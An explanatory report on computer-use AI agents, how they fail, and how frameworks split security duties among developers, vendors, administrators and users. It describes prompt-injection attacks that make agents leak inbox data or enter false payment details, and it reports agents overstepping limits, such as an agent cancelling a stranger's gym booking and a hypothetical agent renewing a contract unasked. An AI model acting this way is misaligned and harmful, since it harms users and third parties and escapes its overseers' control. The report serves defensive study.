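# Security Responsibilities for Computer-Use AI Agents: Developers, Vendors, Administrators and Users

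## How computer-use agents work and how they go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page and operating it through clicks, typing and navigation. A person asks in ordinary language for a result, such as a completed form or a list of flights, and the agent uses the same buttons and menus the person would have used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such agents. They exist largely because so much office work has to be done through pages designed for people. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) lists third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows, which often have no public interface for another program to call.

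Four parties shape what an agent does. The developer trains the model or builds the agent around it. The vendor sells or runs the product, its connectors or its add-ons, and is often the same company as the developer. The administrator sets and enforces the rules of the deploying organisation, which puts the agent into use for its staff or customers. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent acts on the user's behalf. Someone who uses an agent at home has no administrator and works with whatever settings the vendor provides.

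### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for programmers, gives the example of a user asking to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The user's instruction goes to Claude, Anthropic's model, with a list of 17 actions that the model may request, such as taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming in on part of the screen. The model has no information yet about what is on the screen, so it needs a screenshot before it can do much else.

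Once it has the image, the model replies that it will open the web browser and requests a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, followed by another screenshot. This reply is only structured text, and the model has no connection to the machine. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, reads the reply, performs the click, captures the screen and sends the new picture back. The next reply might request a click near the top of the window, the typed words "pictures of cats" and another screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action, which the harness treats as the end of the task. If the model keeps requesting actions, the run ends at a set number of rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample program and twenty in OpenAI's.

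The model works from screenshots, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes how an attacker can exploit that gap with overlays, fake buttons or elements that load late. OpenAI's sample code guards against this by checking, immediately before the click, that the permitted button is still under the cursor. A single reply from the model can also contain several actions, enough to complete a whole operation. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to run the confirmation check before each action, because a check once per reply comes too late. Claude also sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

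Instead of a picture, the harness in OpenAI's browser version can return the text of the page and a list of its controls, each with a short name. To make a visitor badge, the model asks to type "Mira" into the control called "name" and click the one called "save", without specifying screen positions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends another variant, in which the model writes a short program that operates the interface, so one request can combine many actions with loops and conditions. The harness must then judge a script instead of a click, which is presumably harder.

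### Three settings

The loop stays much the same from product to product. What changes is the machine it runs on and the accounts already open there.

Many agents work in the user's own signed-in browser. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes Claude in Chrome, an extension that acts on the page in front of the user with the accounts the user has already signed in to. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* suggests the same arrangement for LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that when the agent Gemini Spark uses the local browser, it can access every site the user can, including signed-in ones.

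With desktop control, an agent can operate ordinary applications as well as web pages. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that Claude can see anything on the screen or in the permitted apps, including other people's private data. It also warns that no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach) separates Claude from the user's applications. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that on a Mac, its agent needs one system permission to see the screen and another to click and type, and that it cannot operate terminal apps, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's own security prompts.

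The remaining option is to give the agent a separate machine, which either the vendor or the customer may run. OpenAI runs the cloud browser in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser keeps its own cookies and sessions, has none of the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins, and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Anthropic's reference version, which the customer runs, puts a small Linux desktop with Firefox and LibreOffice inside a container.

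Real products don't always fit neatly into these categories. Anthropic's and OpenAI's desktop apps now include a browser that runs on the user's computer but starts without the user's logins. Anthropic lets the user import cookies from an ordinary browser, and a full import removes most of the separation. Sign-ins in ChatGPT's cloud browser also persist for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them. The user can also change where the agent works from one task to the next. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* shows a user typing an @ sign in a chat to choose between desktop apps, the built-in browser and regular Chrome.

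### Connector first, then browser, then screen

When a product can reach a service in several ways, it usually tries the most direct one first. A connector is a direct software link between the agent and a service such as email, so the agent doesn't need to use the screen. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office tasks, uses a connector if one exists, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither works. OpenAI similarly recommends a dedicated plugin for data access and repeatable operations, and the screen when the agent has to inspect or operate an app visually.

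Anthropic's reasons are speed and reliability. Claude can pull messages from the chat service Slack through a connector in seconds, whereas working through Slack's windows takes much longer and produces more errors. A connector returns the messages as text in one exchange, while an agent using the screen has to find the channel, click, scroll, take another screenshot and read it, and it can misread something in every round. A browser falls in between in speed and reliability, since the agent can often read the page's text and controls directly. It also works for sites without a connector, such as the web portal in Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*.

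The order in which an agent tries connectors and the screen also affects security, although vendors do not lead with this point. A connector exposes a fixed set of operations, and whoever configures it can leave out "send" or "delete". A screen exposes every button the user could press, so an agent that falls back from connector to screen gains broader access for the sake of convenience. But a connector does not make the content that comes through it trustworthy, and text from a hostile email reaches the model either way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that tools return content straight into the model's reasoning context, so a compromised tool can deliver injected instructions as well as malicious code.

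### The user's access

Websites and applications decide what to allow based on the account. After a sign-in, the browser holds a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the account with each request, and the site serves whoever is operating that browser. An agent in the same browser therefore has the user's access without anyone granting it separately. Jones and colleagues tested mainly OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 product, so their particular attacks may well be out of date. Their description of permissions still fits the products above. The agent acts with the full privileges of the session, including payments and account settings, and the service cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's. OpenAI similarly warns users that sites may treat clicks and form submissions they have approved as coming from their own account.

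It follows that an agent can do serious damage without breaking through anything. Every action is one that the account may take.

Running the agent on a separate machine keeps it out of the user's accounts only until somebody signs in. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user enters the password in a form hidden from the model, which protects the password. But the agent then resumes its task in the signed-in session and can use anything that session gives access to.

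### Why the model confuses instructions with content

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows malicious instructions contained in text or images it reads during a task. The Frontier Model Forum calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which a user types the malicious input into the system. For computer-use agents, the indirect kind is the main concern and is usually what "prompt injection" means.

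The Forum traces the problem to systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In a computer-use agent, the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, the record of earlier actions and the latest screenshot all reach the model as one body of input, from which it produces its next action. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns each screenshot in a message with the same role as the user's own, but marks it as the result of a tool. Developers train their models to give such material less authority. However, this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the loop described above guarantees that the model will follow it. OpenAI's guidance that text on a page "cannot grant permission" describes how an agent should behave but does not enforce that behavior.

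Even with better labelling, an agent would still have to act on much of what it reads. An agent that ignored page text such as "Enter the date as day/month/year" and "session expired, please sign in again" would be useless. A user may even ask the agent to do whatever the latest email from a colleague requests. Whether the agent should follow an instruction on the screen depends on what the user wanted. The model has to work that out from context, and an attacker can write part of that context.

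Text filters do not catch every attack either. Jones and colleagues note that an agent reading screenshots can pick up instructions from a tooltip, a banner or an altered part of the interface, and that these instructions bypass text filters because they arrive as pixels.

Vendors acknowledge that their agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Google calls its browsing model "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection" because it is exposed to untrusted web content. OpenAI has warned that the risk to its Atlas browser may never fully disappear, according to ITPro. Not every attack works, however. Developers measure attack success rates, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, and the results depend heavily on the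 model, the attack and the defences in place.

### Two sources of unauthorised action

An unauthorised action is one outside what the user or organisation permitted, and it can come about with or without an attacker.

In the Frontier Model Forum's example of an attack, an unknown sender emails the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user's email agent reads them, it collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The user may have asked only for a summary of the morning's mail.

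In the other case, neither the task nor anything the agent reads is malicious, but the agent goes too far in trying to finish the task. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for the best price on a replacement part, and the agent finds it and places the order. Google lists purchases among the unexpected results its browsing agent can produce, and Anthropic says Claude may "take unexpected actions to solve problems". Permissions can also fail to prevent something the user never allowed, even when the agent has hardly misbehaved. Anthropic describes a user who has allowed Claude to use an email app but not Chrome. When Claude clicks a link in an email, the link opens in Chrome anyway. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

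The two sources need partly different remedies. A filter that looks for injected instructions does not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing unprompted. A limit on what the agent can reach, or a human check before a payment, applies in both cases because it does not depend on why the agent acts. Some attacks share features of both sources. For example, an attacker can cause the agent to make a mistake by laying a fake button over a real one, which involves no injected instruction.

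### The lethal trifecta

Some practitioners use the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft much more likely: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum applies the term to the email attack, in which the agent can read the inbox, reads mail from strangers, and can send mail. The attack fails if any one of these is removed. The agent might process only mail from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, and the Forum leaves it to those who deploy the agent to weigh that loss against the added security.

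A signed-in browser has all three capabilities from the start, and the ability to communicate is especially hard to remove. An agent can send data out without an email account. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission. Opening a page can also send data out, because an attacker can trick the agent into visiting a web address that contains the stolen data.

The combination also occurs in tasks that seem safe. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to track a package with details from a connected email account and a tracking website. The mailbox is private, strangers wrote some of the mail in it, and the browser can send data to other sites. The browser doesn't have the user's own logins, but that gives little protection here because the connector supplies the private data.

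The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do harm in other ways. An injected instruction can make an agent delete a folder even if the agent has no way to send data out. An agent can also place an unwanted order while trying to be helpful, without having read any hostile content.

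## Which party is responsible for which part of the system

When an agent works in a signed-in browser, its safety depends on the developer, the vendor, the administrator, the user and the company that wrote the website. Some of these parties may never have dealt with one another. During 2026, industry bodies and governments published several schemes for dividing the security work among them. The schemes use different terms for the organisation that deploys the agent: deployer, enterprise, AI customer or operator.

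The schemes share the principle that whoever can change a part of the system should look after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, comes closest to stating this when it asks that security guidance for each actor cover the layers that actor directly controls.

### Dividing by actor and by layer

The Forum names five kinds of actor, including developers, deployers, users and third parties. Developers can anticipate how others are likely to deploy their models, and they still have work to do on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually corrupts what an agent remembers between tasks. Deployers can apply conventional controls, such as isolating the agent's environment, restricting its access, checking inputs and outputs, and watching for odd behaviour. Users decide what to use an agent for, and the potential damage grows with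 the permissions they grant. Third parties, such as merchants and host sites, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

The Forum describes the fifth kind, providers of tools and harnesses, but lists no duties for them. This is odd, because the Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement, since every action passes through it. By the Forum's own principle, whoever supplies the harness should do much of the work.

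The brief also separates layers by how predictably they fail. The model and the harness can fail in ways that are hard to foresee, while the execution environment and tool access suit conventional controls that give the same result every time. An injected instruction that does little inside a tight sandbox could leak data if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Whoever grants that access therefore mostly determines how much damage a successful attack does, while the developer mostly influences how often attacks succeed.

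The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry project whose contributors include Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco, starts from the layers and assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. Its five layers are:

- business and usage, which covers governance, regulatory compliance and decisions about how to deploy AI;
- information, which covers training data and the data agents may access;
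- application, which covers input validation, access controls and safety systems in the finished product;
- platform, which covers the services that host and run models;
- model provider, which covers the model's known weaknesses, the origins of its training data and a process for reporting vulnerabilities.

The Coalition works through a case in which an injected instruction gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The Coalition holds the model provider responsible for how easily injected instructions can sway the base model, and for telling customers about known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for protections in the infrastructure, the application developer for the guardrails and data-access controls that should have prevented the leak, and the deploying organisation for the policy on which data the chatbot could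 reach. Responders can then work out which layer's controls failed and who must fix them, instead of arguing over blame.

This list is a real improvement on having none, but the example has four owners for one leak, and all four layers may have failed together. It is also odd to make a developer "own" the model's susceptibility, since no developer can currently remove it. In practice, owning it probably means reducing it and telling customers how much remains.

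The Coalition also ranks agents by autonomy. It assigns less responsibility to end users, and more to application developers and agent platform providers, as autonomy increases. This fits the principle, because users who approve every click control far more of what an agent does than users who only set its goal.

### Who runs the agent

Security duties for the same model can be quite different depending on whose machines the agent uses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, distinguishes agents that the enterprise manages from agents that a provider's platform manages.

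In an enterprise-managed deployment, the customer runs the agent on its own infrastructure and manages the environment, credentials and access controls. The provider supplies the model's responses and processes the data the customer sends. In a platform-managed deployment, the provider often takes over responsibility for the security of the service, the infrastructure and the separation between customers. The customer still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may reach, what authority it has and when it needs approval. By these definitions, ChatGPT's cloud browser is platform-managed, while a Linux desktop in a container on the customer's own server is enterprise-managed.

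OpenAI also distinguishes harnesses by where they run. A local harness runs on a device or server that the enterprise controls, and may run commands or operate a browser there. Page contents and tool results may still go to the model provider. A remote harness runs elsewhere, and either party may operate it. In a hybrid arrangement, one task crosses both environments, for example when a harness in the provider's cloud uses a connector inside the customer's network. The customer is still responsible for securing that connector, even though a remote agent started the request.

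A harness does not provide isolation by itself, so an organisation that moves the harness onto its own machines to gain control also becomes responsible for isolating it. With a platform-managed agent, the provider handles isolation, but the customer may not be able to see some of the infrastructure. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about the controls it operates.

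### One accountable owner

Parties can divide responsibilities carefully and still leave nobody overseeing the whole system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) addresses this problem. The Alliance, a non-profit, already had the AI Controls Matrix, which distributes 247 control objectives across five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Alliance designed that matrix for ordinary AI services, whereas agents act on their own, keep memories, use tools across organisations and delegate work to sub-agents, which are other agents they direct.

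The new model maps the older assignments onto ten layers of an agent's architecture and identifies gaps specific to agents. It also adds a new role, the Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. For sub-agents, the Alliance defines chains of accountability so that the owner remains accountable when one agent hands a task to another.

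The Agent Owner role only partly fits the principle that duty follows control. The owner is accountable for all of the agent's actions, including those caused by a flaw in a model that the owner may be unable to retrain. This is tolerable because the owner can usually take blunter measures, such as narrowing the agent's access or switching it off. The role therefore needs the authority to do at least one of these.

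### What governments ask of each party

The main official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies divide the work by stage and name the parties to whom each stage is most relevant:

- Design falls to developers. They should give each agent its own verifiable identity and build in points where a human can interrupt it or approve a step.
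- Development falls to developers and vendors. It includes adversarial testing, logging by default and checks on third-party components.
- Deployment falls to vendors and operators, who should model likely threats, start with limited access and expand it gradually.
- Operation also falls to vendors and operators, and includes monitoring and keeping privileges to the minimum.

Vendors appear in three of the four stages, so it is hard for them to claim that their responsibility ends with the sale. The agencies also require system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. The industry schemes treat this question more loosely.

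The advice to customer organisations is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice is hard to reconcile with running an agent in an employee's signed-in browser, which vendors suggest for email and customer records.

In a blog post that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) holds humans accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it gets, the safeguards around it and the consequences. The NCSC says that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people also need both the power and the incentive to intervene, the NCSC adds.

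On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned activity, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that the NCSC addressed the advice to system designers and operators who build the environments in which agents run. The NCSC also told organisations not to rely solely on built-in safeguards, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. Customers therefore keep their own share of responsibility even when the developer has done good work.

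Customers cannot retrain a model, but they can choose what to buy and use the contract to oblige the party that controls the model to exercise that control and report on it. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), advice from Ireland's national cyber security centre, makes procurement part of the customer's duty. A public body should put its security requirements in the procurement specification, before it selects a vendor. It should require contract terms on reporting vulnerabilities, notifying customers of incidents and using their data for training. It should also obtain evidence it can verify, such as a list of the product's software components and independent assurance reports, and check the underlying model provider as well as the vendor.

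Singapore is more explicit about users. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, lists end-user responsibility as one of the framework's four dimensions, alongside limits on the agent's powers, human accountability and technical controls. Organisations are to enable that responsibility through transparency and training. At a minimum, they should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Informing users before holding them responsible seems right, because they cannot reasonably supervise an agent without knowing what it can reach.

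### Controls that two parties share

Credentials are a common example of a control that the platform and the customer share. Some platforms store a customer's credentials and use them on the agent's behalf. OpenAI makes the platform responsible for protecting the credentials and enforcing the access it provides, and the enterprise responsible for constraining, configuring and validating the access it grants. Both parts are necessary. Even if the platform protects a credential perfectly, a misled agent can still use any administrator rights the customer attached to it. Limiting a credential narrowly also offers little protection if the platform lets one customer's agent use another customer's account.

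The vendor designs the approval prompt, the administrator may decide when it appears, and the user answers it. The Frontier Model Forum doubts whether approvals that people ignore or click through count as oversight, and warns of an "illusion of oversight". A prompt that reads only "Allow the agent to continue?" gives even a careful user almost nothing to check. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, as well as the name of the service. Users can fulfill their duty to review an action only if others have given them enough information to judge it.

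The Coalition's rule of one responsible party per component works here if the components are small enough. Approval has no single owner, but it can be divided into the wording of the prompt, the threshold that triggers it and the answer, each of which has one. A responsibility chart with a single row for human oversight will probably hide this division of responsibility.

### Controls that nobody holds

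An agent can take an unauthorised action even when every control works. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have recognised this as a new commitment and escalated it, and conventional software would have stopped because renewal was outside its rules.

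In this case the missing control is a check on whether the action belongs to the task. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. Only the deploying organisation can decide what counts as a new commitment, but it may need a vendor's product that lets it set and enforce the rule. If the product has no such setting, the organisation has to block renewals in its payment system or keep the agent away from payments.

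In a real, messier case from August 2026, an Australian man named Andrew asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, he was running OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, and the agent removed the person at the top. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it could not. The booking system checked whose account was making a booking or joining a list, and refused to let the agent do either for a stranger, but it had no such check for cancellations.

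Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects how much blame falls on the user. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent cancelled a stranger's place after Andrew asked to move up the list. The Next Web, drawing on the original report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says the agent had already cancelled the place, unprompted, while testing what it could do. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* sided with the user, asking whether he was supposed to request a gym class "without hacking anything", when booking things is a standard example in agent marketing.

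Responsibility has to cover the controls a party could reasonably have put in place, as well as those that exist. Otherwise the booking company would bear none, because it had never built a check on cancellations. That single check would have been the surest remedy, since it would have stopped any agent or person from cancelling a stranger's place. This does not excuse the agent's side, since the agent took a destructive step without asking. But the usual division of labour was missing on that side, because Andrew was the user, the administrator and the deploying organisation all at once, with software he had assembled himself.

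The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after the ABC's report, advising individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid granting them broad decision-making authority, and review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. It advised providers of online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. Authentication would not have been enough here, since the system could identify Andrew correctly and still not check whether he was allowed to cancel that booking. The person who lost the place controlled no part of the system, and nobody appears to have told them what happened, so neither piece of advice helps them.

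### Worked example: a supplier's details in a web portal

Suppose an employee of a manufacturer asks an agent to update a supplier's address and bank account in a purchasing portal, using details from an email. The manufacturer bought the agent from its developer, so the developer is also the vendor. The agent runs as an extension in the employee's signed-in browser, and a separate company operates the portal. The table shows who can change each control.

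| Part | Who can change it | Who can only rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, through training and safeguards. The administrator can at most choose another model, if the product offers one. | The employee and the portal operator |
| Harness | The vendor, which decides how it carries out and checks actions. | The administrator and the employee, apart from any settings the vendor exposes; the portal operator |
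| Signed-in session | The employee, by signing in or out. The portal operator sets how long a session lasts and can end it. | The vendor, whose agent gets whatever the session allows |
| Credentials | The manufacturer's portal administrator can narrow the employee's role or close the account. The portal operator decides which roles exist. | The employee, as regards the role; the vendor |
| Site list | The administrator chooses the sites. The vendor builds and maintains the enforcement. | The employee and the portal operator |
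| Approval | The vendor designs the prompt and its default. The administrator may set when it appears, and the employee answers it. | The portal operator |
| Portal itself | The portal operator writes the rules and checks. The manufacturer can switch on any options the operator provides. | The vendor and the employee |

Now suppose the email is forged and the bank account belongs to a criminal. The email only has to contain a false account number, which the agent enters as the employee asked. Because the email need not contain any instruction to the agent, a detector trained to find injected instructions may find nothing. The portal is on the site list, the session is valid, and the employee's role permits the change, so those checks would not stop it either.

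An approval prompt that shows the old and new account numbers is better than one that shows only a "Save" button, but the employee would still have to call the supplier on a known phone number to find out that the new account number is false. The portal could hold every change of bank details until a second person confirms it, which would work whether an agent, a hurried employee or a thief made the change. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means in the portal.

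The portal operator may not know that the manufacturer uses an agent, but the manufacturer can limit the risk itself. If the portal offers suitable roles, the manufacturer can let this employee edit addresses but not bank accounts. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can choose not to use the agent for the part of the job that moves money, or confirm new accounts in its own payment process. The supplier's money is at stake, but the supplier controls nothing in the table.

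Moving the agent changes only some of the responsibilities. If the agent runs in a browser that the vendor hosts, the vendor has to protect the session because it is on the vendor's machine. The manufacturer can no longer see what happens on that machine, but it still has a say in the employee's role in the portal. If the manufacturer instead builds its own agent on a rented model, it becomes responsible for the harness and the isolation around it.

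In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments under a trusted identity. The tool's supplier was responsible for fixing the flaw, but only the organisation could have prevented a compromised minor tool from giving access to its payment system.

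### Does sharing shift the burden to customers?

Critics of shared responsibility worry that a vendor can ship an unsafe default and then blame the customer for leaving it on. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article by someone at a security company, offers some evidence. The article says that over six to eight months the company's researchers found flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or corrupt an AI system's memory. The vendors they reported these to "almost universally" replied that the problem was not theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model itself but treated prompt injection, website vulnerabilities and user error as out of scope. The complaint is hard to check because the article names no vendors, and its author has an interest in the subject. Still, it is plausible that shared responsibility could fail this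 way, with vendors deciding where their own control ends.

The article nevertheless proposes a shared responsibility model borrowed from cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own data, identities and configuration. For AI browsers and tool integrations, vendors would have to enforce sandboxing, permissions and safe interfaces, while customers would vet extensions and manage integrations.

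The comparison with cloud services is imperfect because a model may follow an injected instruction even when the agent vendor's customer has configured everything correctly. The customer's settings can limit the harm, but the weakness is in the model, which only the developer can change. By contrast, a cloud customer who leaves a storage folder open to the public can usually see the mistake and correct it.

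It also matters who decides how responsibilities are divided. The Forum is made up of developers, some of them contributed to the Coalition's framework, and OpenAI sells agents. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and its guide ends with seven actions to take first, all for the customer's security team. This is not surprising in a guide written for such teams, and most of the advice is sound. But a customer who read nothing else would find a long list of its own duties and a much shorter account of the vendor's.

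Vendors' best argument for giving customers some of the responsibility is that only the customer knows the task and the data. A vendor cannot tell whether a supplier changed banks last week, which records are confidential, or whether a contract renewal needs legal review. If it set such rules for every customer, it would block a lot of legitimate work and still miss some harmful actions. The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility similarly for an agent that negotiates supplier contracts. It makes the platform provider responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the organisation for the business rules and the point at which a human must step in.

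This reply is convincing for rules that depend on the customer's business, but it is a much weaker defense of unsafe defaults. The vendor alone chooses the default, and it applies when the customer has not made a choice, so the customer's superior knowledge has not yet been used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore ask developers and vendors to build in fail-safe defaults. They also ask vendors and operators to configure agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a human.

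Some customers are better able than others to make up for a vendor's poor defaults. A government department can demand evidence, negotiate terms and assign staff to configure the product. A home user cannot negotiate and may never open the settings page, so the defaults will determine most of what the agent is allowed to do.

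## What developers and vendors build into the model and the agent

Users who never open the settings page rely on what the developer trained into the model and the protections the vendor put around it. Developers train the model to ignore injected instructions, one classifier scans what the model is about to read, and another reviews what it is about to do. These defences all reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but none is guaranteed to stop every attack. Some researchers have therefore tried to redesign the agent so that certain attacks cannot work.

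### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer needs many example tasks in which a page or email contains an instruction the user never gave. SecAlign, a published method, pairs an answer that continues the user's task with one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to favour the first. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) mentions a related approach that teaches a model to give the user's and vendor's instructions priority over third-party text.

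After training, the model still receives the same mixed input, and there is no separate alarm. If the training worked, its next action serves the user's task, and it may also mention the suspicious text.

Training produces only a preference, and other factors can outweigh it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes a coding test in which an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, 7.0% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and 17.4% when it did not. Turning reasoning off, which people may well do to save time or money, more than doubled the attacker's success rate. The rates for Opus 5 were far lower, at 0.56% with reasoning and 0.41% without.

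Seip and colleagues also ran ten attacks they considered hard against Anthropic's computer-use interface, with its default safety classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every user's task. Claude Sonnet 5 was fooled by two, both emails from an address that closely resembled a colleague's, and sent the impersonator a sales report. Ten attacks are far too few to give a reliable rate, but both emails succeeded because they asked for something a colleague might well ask for and contained no strange command for the model to reject.

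### Scanning what the agent reads

A classifier in this role is a program, often a small model, that scores how closely text or an image resembles an attack before the agent reads it. Anthropic runs such detectors, which it calls probes, in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. For a computer-use agent, the tool result is the new screenshot or page text.

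When the score passes a threshold, the harness can withhold the content, pass it on with a warning, stop the task or ask the user. Asking the user helps only if they can tell an attack from a false alarm.

The vendor has to choose the scanner's threshold. A stricter scanner catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, such as "sign in again to continue". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off when they used other models to look for fake banners on web pages. A narrowly targeted check raised few false alarms but missed other kinds of attack, while a broader check interfered with a good deal of legitimate work.

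Some safeguards work much better than others, so a customer learns little from knowing only that a product has them. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, meaning one that revises its attacks based on how the model responds. The attacker had 100 attempts per test environment. Its success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's previous safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

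In the later coding test on Opus 5 with reasoning, switching on the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 0.56% to 0.18%. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4 out of 40.

### Reviewing each action before it runs

An action reviewer receives the action the model has requested, usually with the user's task. Some Anthropic products offer an "auto mode", which pairs the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Task Shield, a research system, instead checks whether the action contributes to what the user asked for.

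This kind of review can stop an unauthorised action even when no attacker is involved. When the invoice-processing agent tried to renew a subscription on its own initiative, a scanner would have found nothing wrong with the invoices, but a reviewer could have noticed that renewing a contract is not part of processing invoices.

Reviewing clicks is harder than reviewing calls to a connector. A request to send an email includes the recipient and the text, but a request to click at a point on the screen reveals almost nothing about what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. The reviewer therefore needs to know what is under the cursor, and if it gets that from the screenshot, it also sees any content an attacker has placed there. Foerster and colleagues note that attackers could also manipulate the model that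 an earlier system used as its auditor.

Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 1% would get past both. But a message that looks like ordinary business may pass both for the same reason, so multiplying the two miss rates gives an optimistic figure.

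### What the 2026 tests measured

An attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards, and also on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding test above, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but those successes were spread across about a third of the scenarios.

Anthropic's system card compares developers using a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government testers and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models, in scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The attacks are fixed and are not adapted to the model under test.

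Anthropic also ran browser tests against adaptive attackers who had many attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. It says the result applies to Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the product's safeguards were on.

| Test | Model | Attacker | Safeguards | Attack success |
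|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, mixed tasks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | Fixed attacks | No additional ones | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
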